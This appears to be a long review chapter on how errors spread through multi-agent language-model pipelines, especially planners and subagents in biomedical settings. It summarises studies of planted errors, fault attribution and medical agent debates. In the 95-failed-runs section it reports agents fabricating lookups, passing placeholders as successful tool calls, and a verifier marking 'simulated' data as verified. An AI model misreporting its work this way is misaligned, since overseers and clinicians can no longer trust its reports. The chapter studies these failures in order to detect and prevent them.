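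Separately, the planner can only estimate whether the queries were broad enough. One method is to withhold some relevant trials it already knows and check whether the subagent finds them. If the search misses a share m of all relevant trials, the chance that it finds all n known ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. With ten known trials, a search that misses 26% of the literature would still find all ten about 5% of the time. Finding all ten therefore doesn't rule out a serious gap, especially since known trials are often famous ones that any search would find.

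Another method is to run two searches and compare them. If they find n₁ and n₂ relevant trials, with m₁₂ in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m₁₂

If one search finds 40 trials, another finds 30 and they share 24, the estimated total is 50 (40 × 30 ÷ 24). Together the searches found 46, so about four trials are missing. This formula assumes that the searches are independent. Two subagents running on the same model will probably choose similar search terms and miss the same trials, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated number of missing trials too small.

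The planner can still delegate the search if it claims only what the record supports. For example, the harness can confirm that "these queries found four trials in PubMed; ClinicalTrials.gov did not respond," but it can't confirm that "only four trials report liver damage," however carefully the subagent worked.

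## How does an early error reach the final answer?

An early error reaches the final answer when later agents build on it and can't compare it with the source. The error usually changes form as they do. For example, a wrong number goes into a calculation, the result goes into a sentence, and a reader of that sentence can't see which number to check. In a test with financial reports, about six in ten planted errors reached the final text when nothing checked the handoffs between agents, compared with about one in six when a program checked each handoff against the correct figures.

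The evidence comes from agents working on financial reports, web research, software and general-knowledge questions. Some of the questions concern DNA, vaccines or gene editing, but the agents answered them from supplied text or memory, without querying biomedical databases.

### One false number in a four-agent pipeline

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline of four agents that produces a financial report. A researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's text.

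One example starts with Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount the company spent to produce what it sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion.

| Agent | Text after this stage | Needed to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion | The filing |
| Analyst | The cost rose 8.3% in a year | The figures for both years |
| Writer | Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" from supply chain disruptions | The figures, and evidence for the cause |
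| Reviewer | Approval of the report as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning" | The filing, which the reviewer never receives |

The reviewer followed its instructions to check for consistency, and the report is consistent. By then, the analyst had calculated an increase from a false number, and the writer had added an explanation for that increase. Correcting the number in the finished report would leave the explanation in place.

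In an invented drug trial, 4 of 200 patients on the drug had raised liver enzymes, as did 4 of 200 on placebo. A subagent misreads the drug group's 4 as 14. Another subagent then calculates that the drug makes raised enzymes 3.5 times as likely, and the planner writes that the drug "carries a substantial risk of liver damage", without giving a number that a doctor could look up.

### Detection falls along the pipeline

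Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the answers to 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with known answers. A program changed the researcher agent's output before the analyst agent read it, shifting dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

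The study then looked for the errors after each stage in two ways. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same year, searched the text for suspicious claims but had no access to the filings. A program compared the numbers with the known answers, the source passages and the researcher's original text.

| Text examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
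| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned figures into calculations. The reviewer mostly edited and made little difference. At the end, neither method found 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%).

Singh and Pawar interpret the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% as errors becoming harder to detect, but some errors may have disappeared from the text. In a later experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash, they tracked whether each false value was still present. Without any checks, 96.8% of the values were present after the first stage, 65.9% after the writer's stage and 60.7% in the final report. If GPT-4o-mini left out figures at a similar rate, the fall overstates how much harder the remaining errors were to detect. A missing value can still cause harm if a percentage calculated from it remains.

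A better model catches more false numbers but still misses some. When five models searched the researcher's text, where the false numbers were easiest to find, detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. False percentages often looked absurd, but a cost figure that is 13% too high is still plausible for a company of Boeing's size. A false haemoglobin value within the normal range would be just as hard to spot without the patient's record.

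### Boundary checks compared with an end check

The Gemini experiment compared three versions of the pipeline. One had no checks, and another ran a number-matching program after the last agent. The third ran the same program at each handoff, marked the figures it rejected, and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected ones.

| Result | No check | End check | Boundary checks |
|---|---|---|---|
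| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because the end check only recorded errors after the last agent had finished and couldn't change the report. The 2.3-point difference between it and the unchecked pipeline can therefore only be variation between runs. A real harness could withhold a flagged report or send it back to the writer. In the earlier experiment, the comparison program still found 67.1% of the errors after the last stage, so an end check that could act on the errors it found might have done much better than 58.4%.

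The experiment shows that correcting figures before other agents use them removes most false values. Correcting a figure at the first handoff also takes only one change, while correcting it at the end may require new calculations and new prose.

#### Why the reports got worse

The boundary checks made 266 interventions, and only one rejected a correct value. Quality fell because in 87 cases (32.7%) a later agent dropped the false figure without inserting the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input instead of relying on the agent to follow an annotation.

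The score measures a report's internal consistency without comparing it with the filings, so a smooth report built on the incorrect figure of $71.2 billion can score higher than an accurate report with a missing figure. It is also uncertain how much boundary checks lower the score. The score with boundary checks was 0.51 below the score with an end check but only 0.23 below the score with no check. The end-check and no-check pipelines produced their reports in the same way, yet their scores differ by 0.28.

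If a biomedical report leaves out a laboratory result without saying so, a reader may assume the result was normal, which can be dangerous. The harness should therefore require a visible note wherever a check has removed a value.

### Can one multiply the misses?

Singh and Pawar model the pipeline as a Markov process, in which an error's chance of passing the next check depends only on its current form. If sₖ is the share of errors that check k misses, the share that survives a pipeline of n agents is

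P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so the formula gives

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%

The measured survival was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to numbers that the program failed to match because an agent had rounded or reformatted them.

The product predicts the share of errors that escape all three checks, so comparing it with that share is a more direct test. The checks together caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% escaped, more than twice the predicted share. Fewer errors than that reached the final report, presumably because agents left some of the false values out of later texts.

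The counts show where the formula goes wrong. The first check missed about 85 of the 346 errors. If misses at successive checks were independent, the other two checks would let through 0.483 × 0.893, or 43%, of those 85, which is about 37 errors. In fact they let through about 80, or 94%:

P(escaping all) = P(missed by the first) × P(missed by the rest, given that the first missed it) ≈ 0.246 × 0.94 ≈ 0.23

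The later checks mostly recognised errors that the first had already caught, and added only 1.5 percentage points. This is expected when the same program runs three times with the same reference values, because a number in a format it can't match the first time is likely to pass the next time too. Singh and Pawar's forecast that 8% to 12% of errors would survive a six-agent pipeline with checks depends on the same multiplication, so it is probably too optimistic.

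A biomedical system would gain more from checks that work differently from one another, because a format that causes one check to miss an error may not affect another. For example, one check could compare the numbers in a subagent's report with the database response, and another could recalculate the statistics from the underlying table.

### The checks had the right answers

These results come from favourable conditions, because the program compared each figure with FinanceBench's answers, the source passages and the researcher's text from before the errors were added. A biomedical system rarely has such reference values, since doctors usually ask it questions they can't already answer.

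The harness has the tool's response, so a boundary check can confirm that a subagent copied a potassium level of 6.2 correctly. But the check can't detect a search under the wrong code, as in the amoxicillin case, because the subagent's report matches the tool's response.

Number matching also misses errors in wording, such as a change from "associated with" to "causes". Singh and Pawar expect different rates in medicine, and they did not test errors smaller than 5%, which a check with a 2% tolerance would catch less reliably. 16.2% is therefore a poor estimate for biomedicine, but the argument still applies for checking a value before another agent transforms it.

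### Where errors began in 95 failed runs

Singh and Pawar placed every error at the start. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that arose naturally in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most runs involved general research questions that required web searches, files or code. Anthropic's model Claude read each log in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure.

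The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. It then took about two thirds of the run to show up as a wrong answer or a stalled task. In between, agents reused the faulty plan or belief a median of five times.

Failures most often began with a wrong decision made with adequate information (42% of runs). In another 26%, an agent fabricated something, for instance by reporting a lookup it had never performed or by passing a placeholder, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", to a tool that then reported success. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped information it had received. These errors resemble silent ingestion. They occurred a median of 8.5 steps before the failure, compared with 5 for fabrications, but there were only ten of them.

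In ten runs, the error came from the planner's first message, which gave the agents a garbled or substituted version of the task, so they worked on the wrong question. A check on their individual results would have found this only if it also included the user's original question.

#### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

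In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but the system still did not recover. The planner typically changed its next action but kept the assumption behind it, so the problem returned in another form. A medical planner that wrongly assumed a patient had no allergies might likewise respond to a warning about one penicillin by choosing another.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their figures can't show how often agents overlook contradictions in general. If agents had noticed the evidence and removed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The labels also come from a language model, Claude, and people have not yet checked them systematically. In 52 of the 88 runs that already had a human label, Claude placed the error's origin within one step of the human's choice, although the two labels answer slightly different questions.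 The researchers checked by hand only the 11 runs in which Claude placed the origin later than the human did.

For each run, the annotator also judged which safeguards could have reached the error:

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking a belief against the environment again before acting | 43% |
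| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

These judgements are based on the logs, and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. Requiring a source for every fact was most often judged the most direct remedy, mainly because it would have blocked fabrications. DeepEvidence already applies this rule to its evidence graph.

Restarting from an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restarted agents would have repeated it.

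### Which agent or step caused the failure?

Developers need to know where a failure began in order to repair a system. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can identify that point. The study collected 220 failed runs from three systems for web research, general questions and software. Human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

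The main method gave a model the log and let it search for relevant parts. The amount of information made a large difference:

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only, plus the task's correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| Full log, without the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Full log and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full log, the correct answer and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

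Even with the full log and the correct answer, the model misidentified the faulty step in about seven of ten cases. The experts did not always agree either, so some of the difficulty lies in the task itself. Before they discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Attribution also depends on how responsibility is defined. Suppose that an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it. Chen and colleagues hold the verifier responsible, because the run could still have recovered until then, whereas Wang and colleagues record the invention as the origin. In the amoxicillin case, a developer using the first rule might improve the boundary check, if there was one, and a developer using the second would fix the wrong allergy code, but a hospital would want both repairs.

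Sometimes a wrong final answer comes from the harness rather than from any agent. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose system with a planner and four subagents. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the planner and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the planner in 21 of those 25 runs. This result comes from a text search and doesn't depend on Claude's annotations. A biomedical harness should report such a crash as a failure, since a doctor can't distinguish a fallback answer from a considered one.

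### Predicting how far an error will spread

A developer could measure how each agent responds to bad input and calculate the effect on the whole system, instead of tracing a failure after it happens. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

The researchers run each question twice, once normally and once with an error in the input. A language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed. There are four scores, for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. For each agent v, REPA then estimates two matrices:

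x_in = A_v f

x_out = M_v x_in

Here f contains the changes in everything that feeds into the agent, including the reports of earlier agents. A_v describes how those changes combine in the agent's input, x_in, and M_v describes how the agent passes them on to its output, x_out. REPA needs matrices because one type of error can cause another, as when a factual error makes an answer irrelevant.

As a simplified example with single numbers, suppose an error of 0.5 enters a subagent's input and the subagent passes on 80% of it, leaving an error of 0.4 in its report. The planner also reads other reports, so its combined input changes by only half as much, 0.2. If the planner passes on 90% of that, the error in the final answer is 0.18. When an error can reach the planner by several routes, REPA adds the contributions from each route.

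#### How good are the predictions?

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models from 2024 and 2026, in six arrangements of agents. The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After REPA estimated the matrices, its only inputs were the size of the initial error and the order in which the agents ran.

REPA's predictions of how far errors spread had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread, where 1 means that the prediction puts all the conditions in the right order. Direct regression, which estimates the final error from the initial one and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA's advantage was much smaller in predicting the size of the error. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. REPA is therefore more useful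 for finding the arrangement most vulnerable to errors than for estimating how wrong an answer will be.

The measurements also depend on a language model's scores. Yu and colleagues audited their scoring model and found that it agreed well with two stronger models on factual errors, but they note that this audit doesn't validate the older scores used to calculate the 0.84. In a wider test of ten subjects and question sets, including DNA and CRISPR gene editing, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. None of these tasks involved biomedical databases, so a developer would need to measure a biomedical system's own agents before using the method.

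#### One misled agent or all of them

An error did far more damage when every agent received it. On average across the six arrangements, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the input shared by all the agents contained a factual error. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

This suggests that a mistake in a shared file or in an instruction to every subagent is especially dangerous in a planner-and-subagent system. An error confined to one subagent can still be dangerous. The agents in this test could compensate for one another's errors because they worked on the same question, but in the amoxicillin case, only one subagent searched the allergy record, and no other agent had information that could contradict its findings.

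#### Finding the faulty agent

REPA can also help to locate a fault. The agent whose output has deteriorated most may be working correctly on bad input, so REPA subtracts the deterioration that earlier agents explain:

r_v = max(0, Δh_v − Σ_u w_vu Δh_u)

Δh_v is the decline in agent v's performance, and the sum adds the declines of the agents that feed into v, each weighted by its estimated influence. REPA treats the agent with the highest r_v as the most likely source of the fault. Yu and colleagues tested this by disabling the first agent in a workflow. Choosing the agent with the largest change found the fault in 43% of cases, while REPA found it in 77%.

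In a separate test, an agent's function was disabled, and each method could restore one agent's original instructions. Restoring the agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, almost the undamaged system's 0.32. These faults were deliberately introduced into a small model's instructions and may be easier to locate than a misread laboratory value.

### Do more agents multiply errors?

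*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent arrangements, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them from 2025. The abstract reports the often-quoted result that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a central planner limits this to 4.4 times. Google Research's short summary, which has the same title, describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

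The revised paper defines it differently, using two measures. The well-known figures are for the trace-level measure. These are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs.

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 |
| Central planner with subagents | 4.4 |
| Central planner, with subagents that also exchange messages | 5.1 |
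| Agents that debate without a planner | 7.8 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 |

The other measure compares how often a multi-agent system (MAS) and a single-agent system (SAS) fail:

A_task = E_MAS / E_SAS

E is the share of tasks that a system fails. By this measure, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so their failure rates were 63.0% and 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.18. The larger figure, 17.2, can't be a ratio of failure rates, because 17.2 times 53.4% is more than 900%.

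The independent agents also couldn't correct one another, because each worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figure for a central planner to its review of the subagents' outputs. However, in their statistical model, which also included measures such as efficiency and the amount of communication, trace-level amplification had no significant relationship with success (p = 0.658). The figures therefore don't establish that a planner catches three quarters of its subagents' mistakes.

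A central planner reduced failures on one task and increased them on another. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate parts, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, so failures fell by 43%. On PlanCraft, a planning task in the game Minecraft where each step depends on the one before, success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%, so failures rose by about two thirds. A literature search across several databases is more like the financial task, while a bioinformatics analysis in which each step uses the file from the previous step is more like PlanCraft.

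#### When later agents correct errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors became less common as agents revised one another's answers. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including DNA, vaccines and CRISPR, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of it lacked factual support. In the three-agent chains, this score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

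The researchers also followed unsupported claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4% and deleted 11.4%. They kept 21.3%, worsened 7.3% and changed the rest in other ways.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models. Judging by the averages for each model, GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer in these chains, and Llama-3-70B, the lowest-scoring of the three models, always wrote the third. A separate test changed the order. The final score was 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 came last, compared with about 0.42 when it came first. Revision still seems to improve the answers, but by less than the headline figures.

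It also lowered factual accuracy slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, because agents sometimes removed correct details along with unsupported ones. In a medical answer, the lost detail could be a rare side effect.

These corrections don't contradict the errors that survived in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, because the later agents in the two studies had different information. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and the models knew the topics from training. Singh and Pawar's analyst saw only the researcher's text, and its model was unlikely to remember the exact figure in a company's filing. A planner could similarly correct a subagent's mistake about how vaccines work, but it can't correct a wrong potassium level without access to the patient's record.

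## Do medical agents that consult one another catch errors?

Agents that discuss a medical question catch some mistakes, but they also persuade one another to abandon correct answers. In a test of six such designs, the groups were on average no more accurate than a single model. Giving each agent a separate task works much better, but the improvement comes mainly from separating the tasks rather than from the agents checking one another.

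### Why a second opinion should help

Agents with different roles might catch each other's errors, as a pathologist may notice something that a surgeon misses. An agent with one small task also has less to read and less to confuse, and a group can outvote a member that is wrong.

Suppose that three agents each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the group takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

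3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4% of cases

When three agents are each wrong in 20% of cases, and half of those errors come from a misreading they all share, their majority vote is wrong in about 13% of cases. If they share every error, the vote is wrong in 20% of cases, no better than a single agent. Voting therefore helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, which is doubtful when they are copies of one model working from the same description.

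### Six medical designs and a single model

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether medical agents that consult one another catch errors, using a method they call MedAgentAudit, in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They first posted the study in October 2025 and have since revised it.

The six designs organise consultation differently. In MedAgents and ColaCare, specialist agents analyse the case, another agent combines their views, and the specialists review the result, for several rounds if they disagree. In MAC, general medical experts debate until a supervisor finds a consensus. ReConcile uses a vote weighted by confidence, HealthcareAgent adds safety reviewers to a first analysis, and MDAgents chooses the team size based on the question's difficulty.

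Each design answered multiple-choice questions from six collections, three with text only and three with pathology or radiology images. It ran on four models for the text-only questions and four for the image questions, all from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. All the agents in a run used the same model. With 100 questions for each combination of design, collection and model, this made 14,400 cases.

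Across all the questions, the single models answered 73.7% correctly and the six designs 70.2% to 74.3%. The differences were larger for some models and question sets. GPT-5.2 answered 77% of questions about research abstracts correctly on its own, but only 67% to 72% in the six designs. On one set of radiology images, Gemini 3 Flash scored 69% alone and 72% to 79% in the designs. Some of this variation is due to chance, since each of these scores is based on 100 questions.

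Zhu and colleagues examined the discussions by having a language model label the faults in 720 logs. Two clinical experts then merged the labels into ten types. An automated auditor running on Gemini 3 Flash checked for these faults at fixed steps of every run, without changing it.

| Failure | Share of cases | Flags that experts confirmed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating first views without adding anything | 98.42% | 17 |
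| Answering without the specialist knowledge of the assigned role | 42.73% | 12 |
| Accepting a claim because of who made it (authority bias) | 28.76% | 13 |
| Choosing the wrong specialists for the question | 22.71% | 19 |
| Changing the conclusion between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 |
| Reporting an observation that the case does not support | 16.63% | 13 |
| Leaving a conflict between agents unresolved | 9.33% | 14 |
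| Combining incompatible arguments for the same answer | 5.48% | 17 |
| Overruling a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 |
| Ignoring the image or the question | 4.59% | 17 |

The rate of wrong specialists includes only designs that choose their own specialists, and the rate of changed conclusions includes only cases with more than one round.

### How reliable are these rates?

For each type of failure, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not. Three clinical experts judged each step by majority vote. They confirmed 152 of the 200 flags and found a failure in six of the 200 unflagged steps.

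In the study's sample, the auditor correctly left an average of about 81% of failure-free steps unflagged (a specificity of 0.808) and wrongly flagged the rest, about one in five.

The auditor can't have flagged a fifth of failure-free steps across the whole study, because it would then have reported every type of failure in roughly a fifth of cases or more, and it reported an overruled minority in only 5.11%. The specificity is low because the researchers filled half of the sample with flagged steps, which, for most types of failure, are much rarer in ordinary runs.

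The share of confirmed flags is a better basis for correcting the rates:

true rate ≈ f × c + (1 − f) × m

The auditor flagged authority bias in 35.3% of first attempts to combine the agents' views. Experts confirmed 13 of 20 flags and found no failures in unflagged steps, which gives a corrected rate of about 23%.

The correction doesn't always lower a rate. For unsupported observations, the experts rejected seven of the 20 flags but also found two failures among the 20 unflagged steps. Since most steps are unflagged, the missed failures could offset the false alarms. With such small samples, the rates show little more than which failures are common and which are rare. The experts also often disagreed with one another about authority bias, where their agreement was 0.48 (1 is perfect).

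The auditor found unsupported observations in 40.2% of the first image readings by a small Qwen model, 8.3% of those by GPT-5.2 and 3.6% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini may well be the most accurate of the three, but the auditor also runs on Gemini 3 Flash, so it might make the same misreadings and fail to flag them.

### From a misread label to a unanimous wrong answer

One audited case shows how a group of agents can lose a correct answer. Agents running on the small Qwen model in the MAC design had to decide whether a photograph showed the petrous part of the temporal bone, a dense piece of the skull around the inner ear. The correct answer was yes.

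In the first round, one agent correctly answered yes, but in its explanation it mistook a post-mortem specimen for an operation. It called a white specimen label a "surgical clamp" and described the scene as a "surgical exposure". No agent corrected this in the discussion that followed, and they all incorrectly settled on no.

A check on the first agent's answer would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the description. The auditor only observed the run, so the case doesn't prove that the imaginary clamp caused the answer to change. Rerunning the discussion with a correct description would test that.

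The auditor found such misreadings in 15% to 23% of first readings in the three image collections, compared with 2% to 4% in the text collections. A planner that receives a subagent's description of a scan and never opens the scan is exposed to the same error.

#### Agreement without a new look

The 98.42% rate for repetition is less alarming than it looks, because a case counts if one agent repeats itself once, and most cases include several reviews. The rate for single steps was 86.89%. If three reviewers each independently repeated earlier views at that rate, 99.8% of cases would count.

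Repeating a correct view also does no harm. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the auditor found repetition in 91% of first-round reviews, but the designs answered 89% of the questions correctly. The repetition rate therefore measures how seldom a review added information and isn't an error rate.

Consultation does harm when the first view is wrong. One question was whether ultrasound before the puncture makes it easier to place a catheter in a neck vein. In the study, it helped 52 patients and made no difference for the other 188, so the right answer was "maybe". Three specialist agents looked at the 52 patients and answered yes. A radiology agent then reviewed the combined answer, repeated the same comparison and added general remarks about good practice, and the final answer was a unanimous yes.

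### Titles and votes in place of evidence

Authority bias occurs when the agent that combines the views relies on a speaker's title, or on longer and more technical wording, without checking the claim against the case. In one example, an infant was healthy at birth and fell ill after starting baby food. Agents labelled as specialists in paediatrics, genetics and neonatology all diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar found in milk, and said that baby food had introduced lactose.

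Milk also contains lactose, so the infant should have fallen ill much earlier. The correct diagnosis was hereditary fructose intolerance. The combining agent nevertheless kept the wrong answer, citing the agreement of "all three specialists", which were the same small model, Qwen3-8B, given three different job titles.

In another case, the combining agent followed the majority. The agents were asked whether a brain scan showed that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. The radiology agent correctly said yes, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents said no. The combining agent noted that imaging expertise was relevant, then chose no because two of the three agents supported it. A rule to trust the radiology agent would have given the right answer this time, but that is authority bias again, and only another look at the scan could settle the question.

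Both failures were more common in later rounds. The auditor flagged authority bias in 35.30% of syntheses in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. The rate of overruling a correct minority rose from 3.75% to 17.42% and then 18.75%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that authority bias strengthens as the discussion goes on.

The figures don't establish that the bias grows over the rounds, because each round covers a different set of cases. The auditor checked 4,802 syntheses in the first round, 310 in the second and 96 in the third. The systems go on to another round mainly when the agents haven't agreed, so the later rounds contain the disputed cases, and only disputed cases can have a correct minority. Comparing the same 96 cases across all three rounds would show whether the bias grows.

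None of these systems searched databases or used tools, so the findings apply directly to agents that discuss a case they have been given, and only by analogy to a planner that collects reports from subagents.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates among agents, some of which had tools. Each agent first answered alone. It then saw the other agents' answers, reasons and confidence, and could revise its own answer, usually for up to five rounds. The tasks covered finance, programming, ethics, general knowledge and medicine, and most of the agents were older open models.

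The researchers analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, including 281 on medical exam questions. In 300 of the 3,211 (9.3%), an agent had a relevant tool result or piece of evidence that the group ignored or never received. In a planner-and-subagent system, such evidence would be in a subagent's log but would not affect the answer.

When agents ignored a tool result during a debate, they had often agreed with one another too soon beforehand. After agreeing too soon, they ignored a tool result 11.6% of the time, 2.8 times the rate in comparable debates without early agreement. This association does not show that early agreement caused the agents to ignore evidence, and they also often agreed too soon after ignoring it.

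Pitre and colleagues then looked at 500 multi-round debates that ended correctly. Of these, 91.2% contained at least one error, and mistakes with tools or evidence were about as common as in the failed debates (39% and 38%). But the groups in successful debates recovered more often. Agents held on to a wrong interpretation in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones. The true gap is probably smaller, because the labelling prompt for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while the one for successful debates made no assumption about the outcome.

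Adding agents made it harder for a correct minority to prevail. With three agents, a correct minority won against a wrong majority in 7.9% of debates and lost in 11.4%. With seven, it won in 2.5% and lost in 17.7%. The agents' confidence did not help distinguish right debates from wrong ones. It rose more during wrong debates, which ended with an average confidence of 89%, compared with 93% in right ones.

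In the medical debates, a correct minority lost only 1.8% of the time, and in 56% of debates the group moved from a wrong initial majority to the right answer. These results look much better, but many of the apparent recoveries probably happened because agents first gave no answer and later gave one, rather than because they corrected a mistake. The initial majority counted as wrong in 93% of the medical debates, which is worse than guessing, and in about half of them at least one agent gave no usable answer at some point.

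### One worker for each task

The strongest medical result in favour of using several agents comes from a design in which the agents don't consult one another. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on batches of 5 to 80 clinical tasks involving retrieving information, extracting data and calculating doses. Either one agent handled the whole batch, or a planner assigned each task to a separate worker.

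| Tasks in the batch | Single agent | Planner with one worker per task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.1% | 90.6% |
| 80 | 16.6% | 65.3% |

Given 80 tasks, the single agent would get about 13 right and the workers about 52. The version with the planner also used up to 65 times fewer tokens, because no worker had the text of the other tasks in its context.

No worker in this experiment used another's output. If one miscalculated a dose, the mistake spoiled only one answer, but no other agent could notice it. The study therefore measures the benefit of isolating tasks, not how errors spread or whether a second agent finds them. Its result fits the earlier finding that a central planner helps when a task divides into separate parts.

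The workers' version still lost 25 points of accuracy as the batch grew from 5 to 80 tasks, so isolation wasn't complete. Accuracy perhaps fell because the planner had more to assign and collect. Klang and colleagues first posted their paper in August 2025, so newer models may handle a long batch better.

Diagnosis is harder to divide in this way. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used the records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. It split the work into gathering information, interpreting it and choosing a diagnosis, with each stage depending on the previous one. Systems with a specialised model for each stage generally did better than single agents. But a system built from the best component for each stage diagnosed only 67.7% of patients correctly, despite an information accuracy of 85.5%, while a top multi-agent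 system diagnosed 77.4% correctly. A subagent's own test score is therefore a poor guide to how well the next agent will use its output.

### The same health questions with one agent and with several

*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, October 2026) allows a direct comparison of the errors. The study tested a Korean system that explains health checkup results. A user might ask it to review a blood pressure trend, say whether the trend is worrying and suggest lifestyle changes. The system sends each part of the request to a different agent, runs the agents in parallel and merges their answers.

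The 120 test questions had two to four parts each and were about five synthetic patient records. The single-agent version picked one part of each question and ran only the agent for that part. It ran only a third of the agents the questions required, so the comparison was bound to favour the full system on completeness.

The full system did score higher, at 1.80 out of 2 compared with 1.70. A language model that scored the answers against the records found serious errors in 18 of the single-agent answers (15.0%) and 16 of the multi-agent answers (13.3%). Some answers had more than one:

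| Serious error | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or wrong number | 6 | 2 |
| Missing evidence | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong year | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong status, such as "normal" for an abnormal value | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong direction of a trend | 0 | 4 |
| Naming or dosing a medicine | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 20 |

The full system made fewer mistakes with numbers than the single agent did, but more in interpreting them. A plausible reason is that it ran the agent that looks up the record more often and attempted interpretations that the single agent left out. The counts for individual errors are too small to make this more than a guess. The full system's answers were 34% longer, and it made about 2.9 serious errors per 10,000 characters, compared with 4.2 for the single agent.

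As in Klang and colleagues' experiment, the agents did not read one another's work, so an agent that had the blood pressure values could not flag the error when another described a rising trend as falling.

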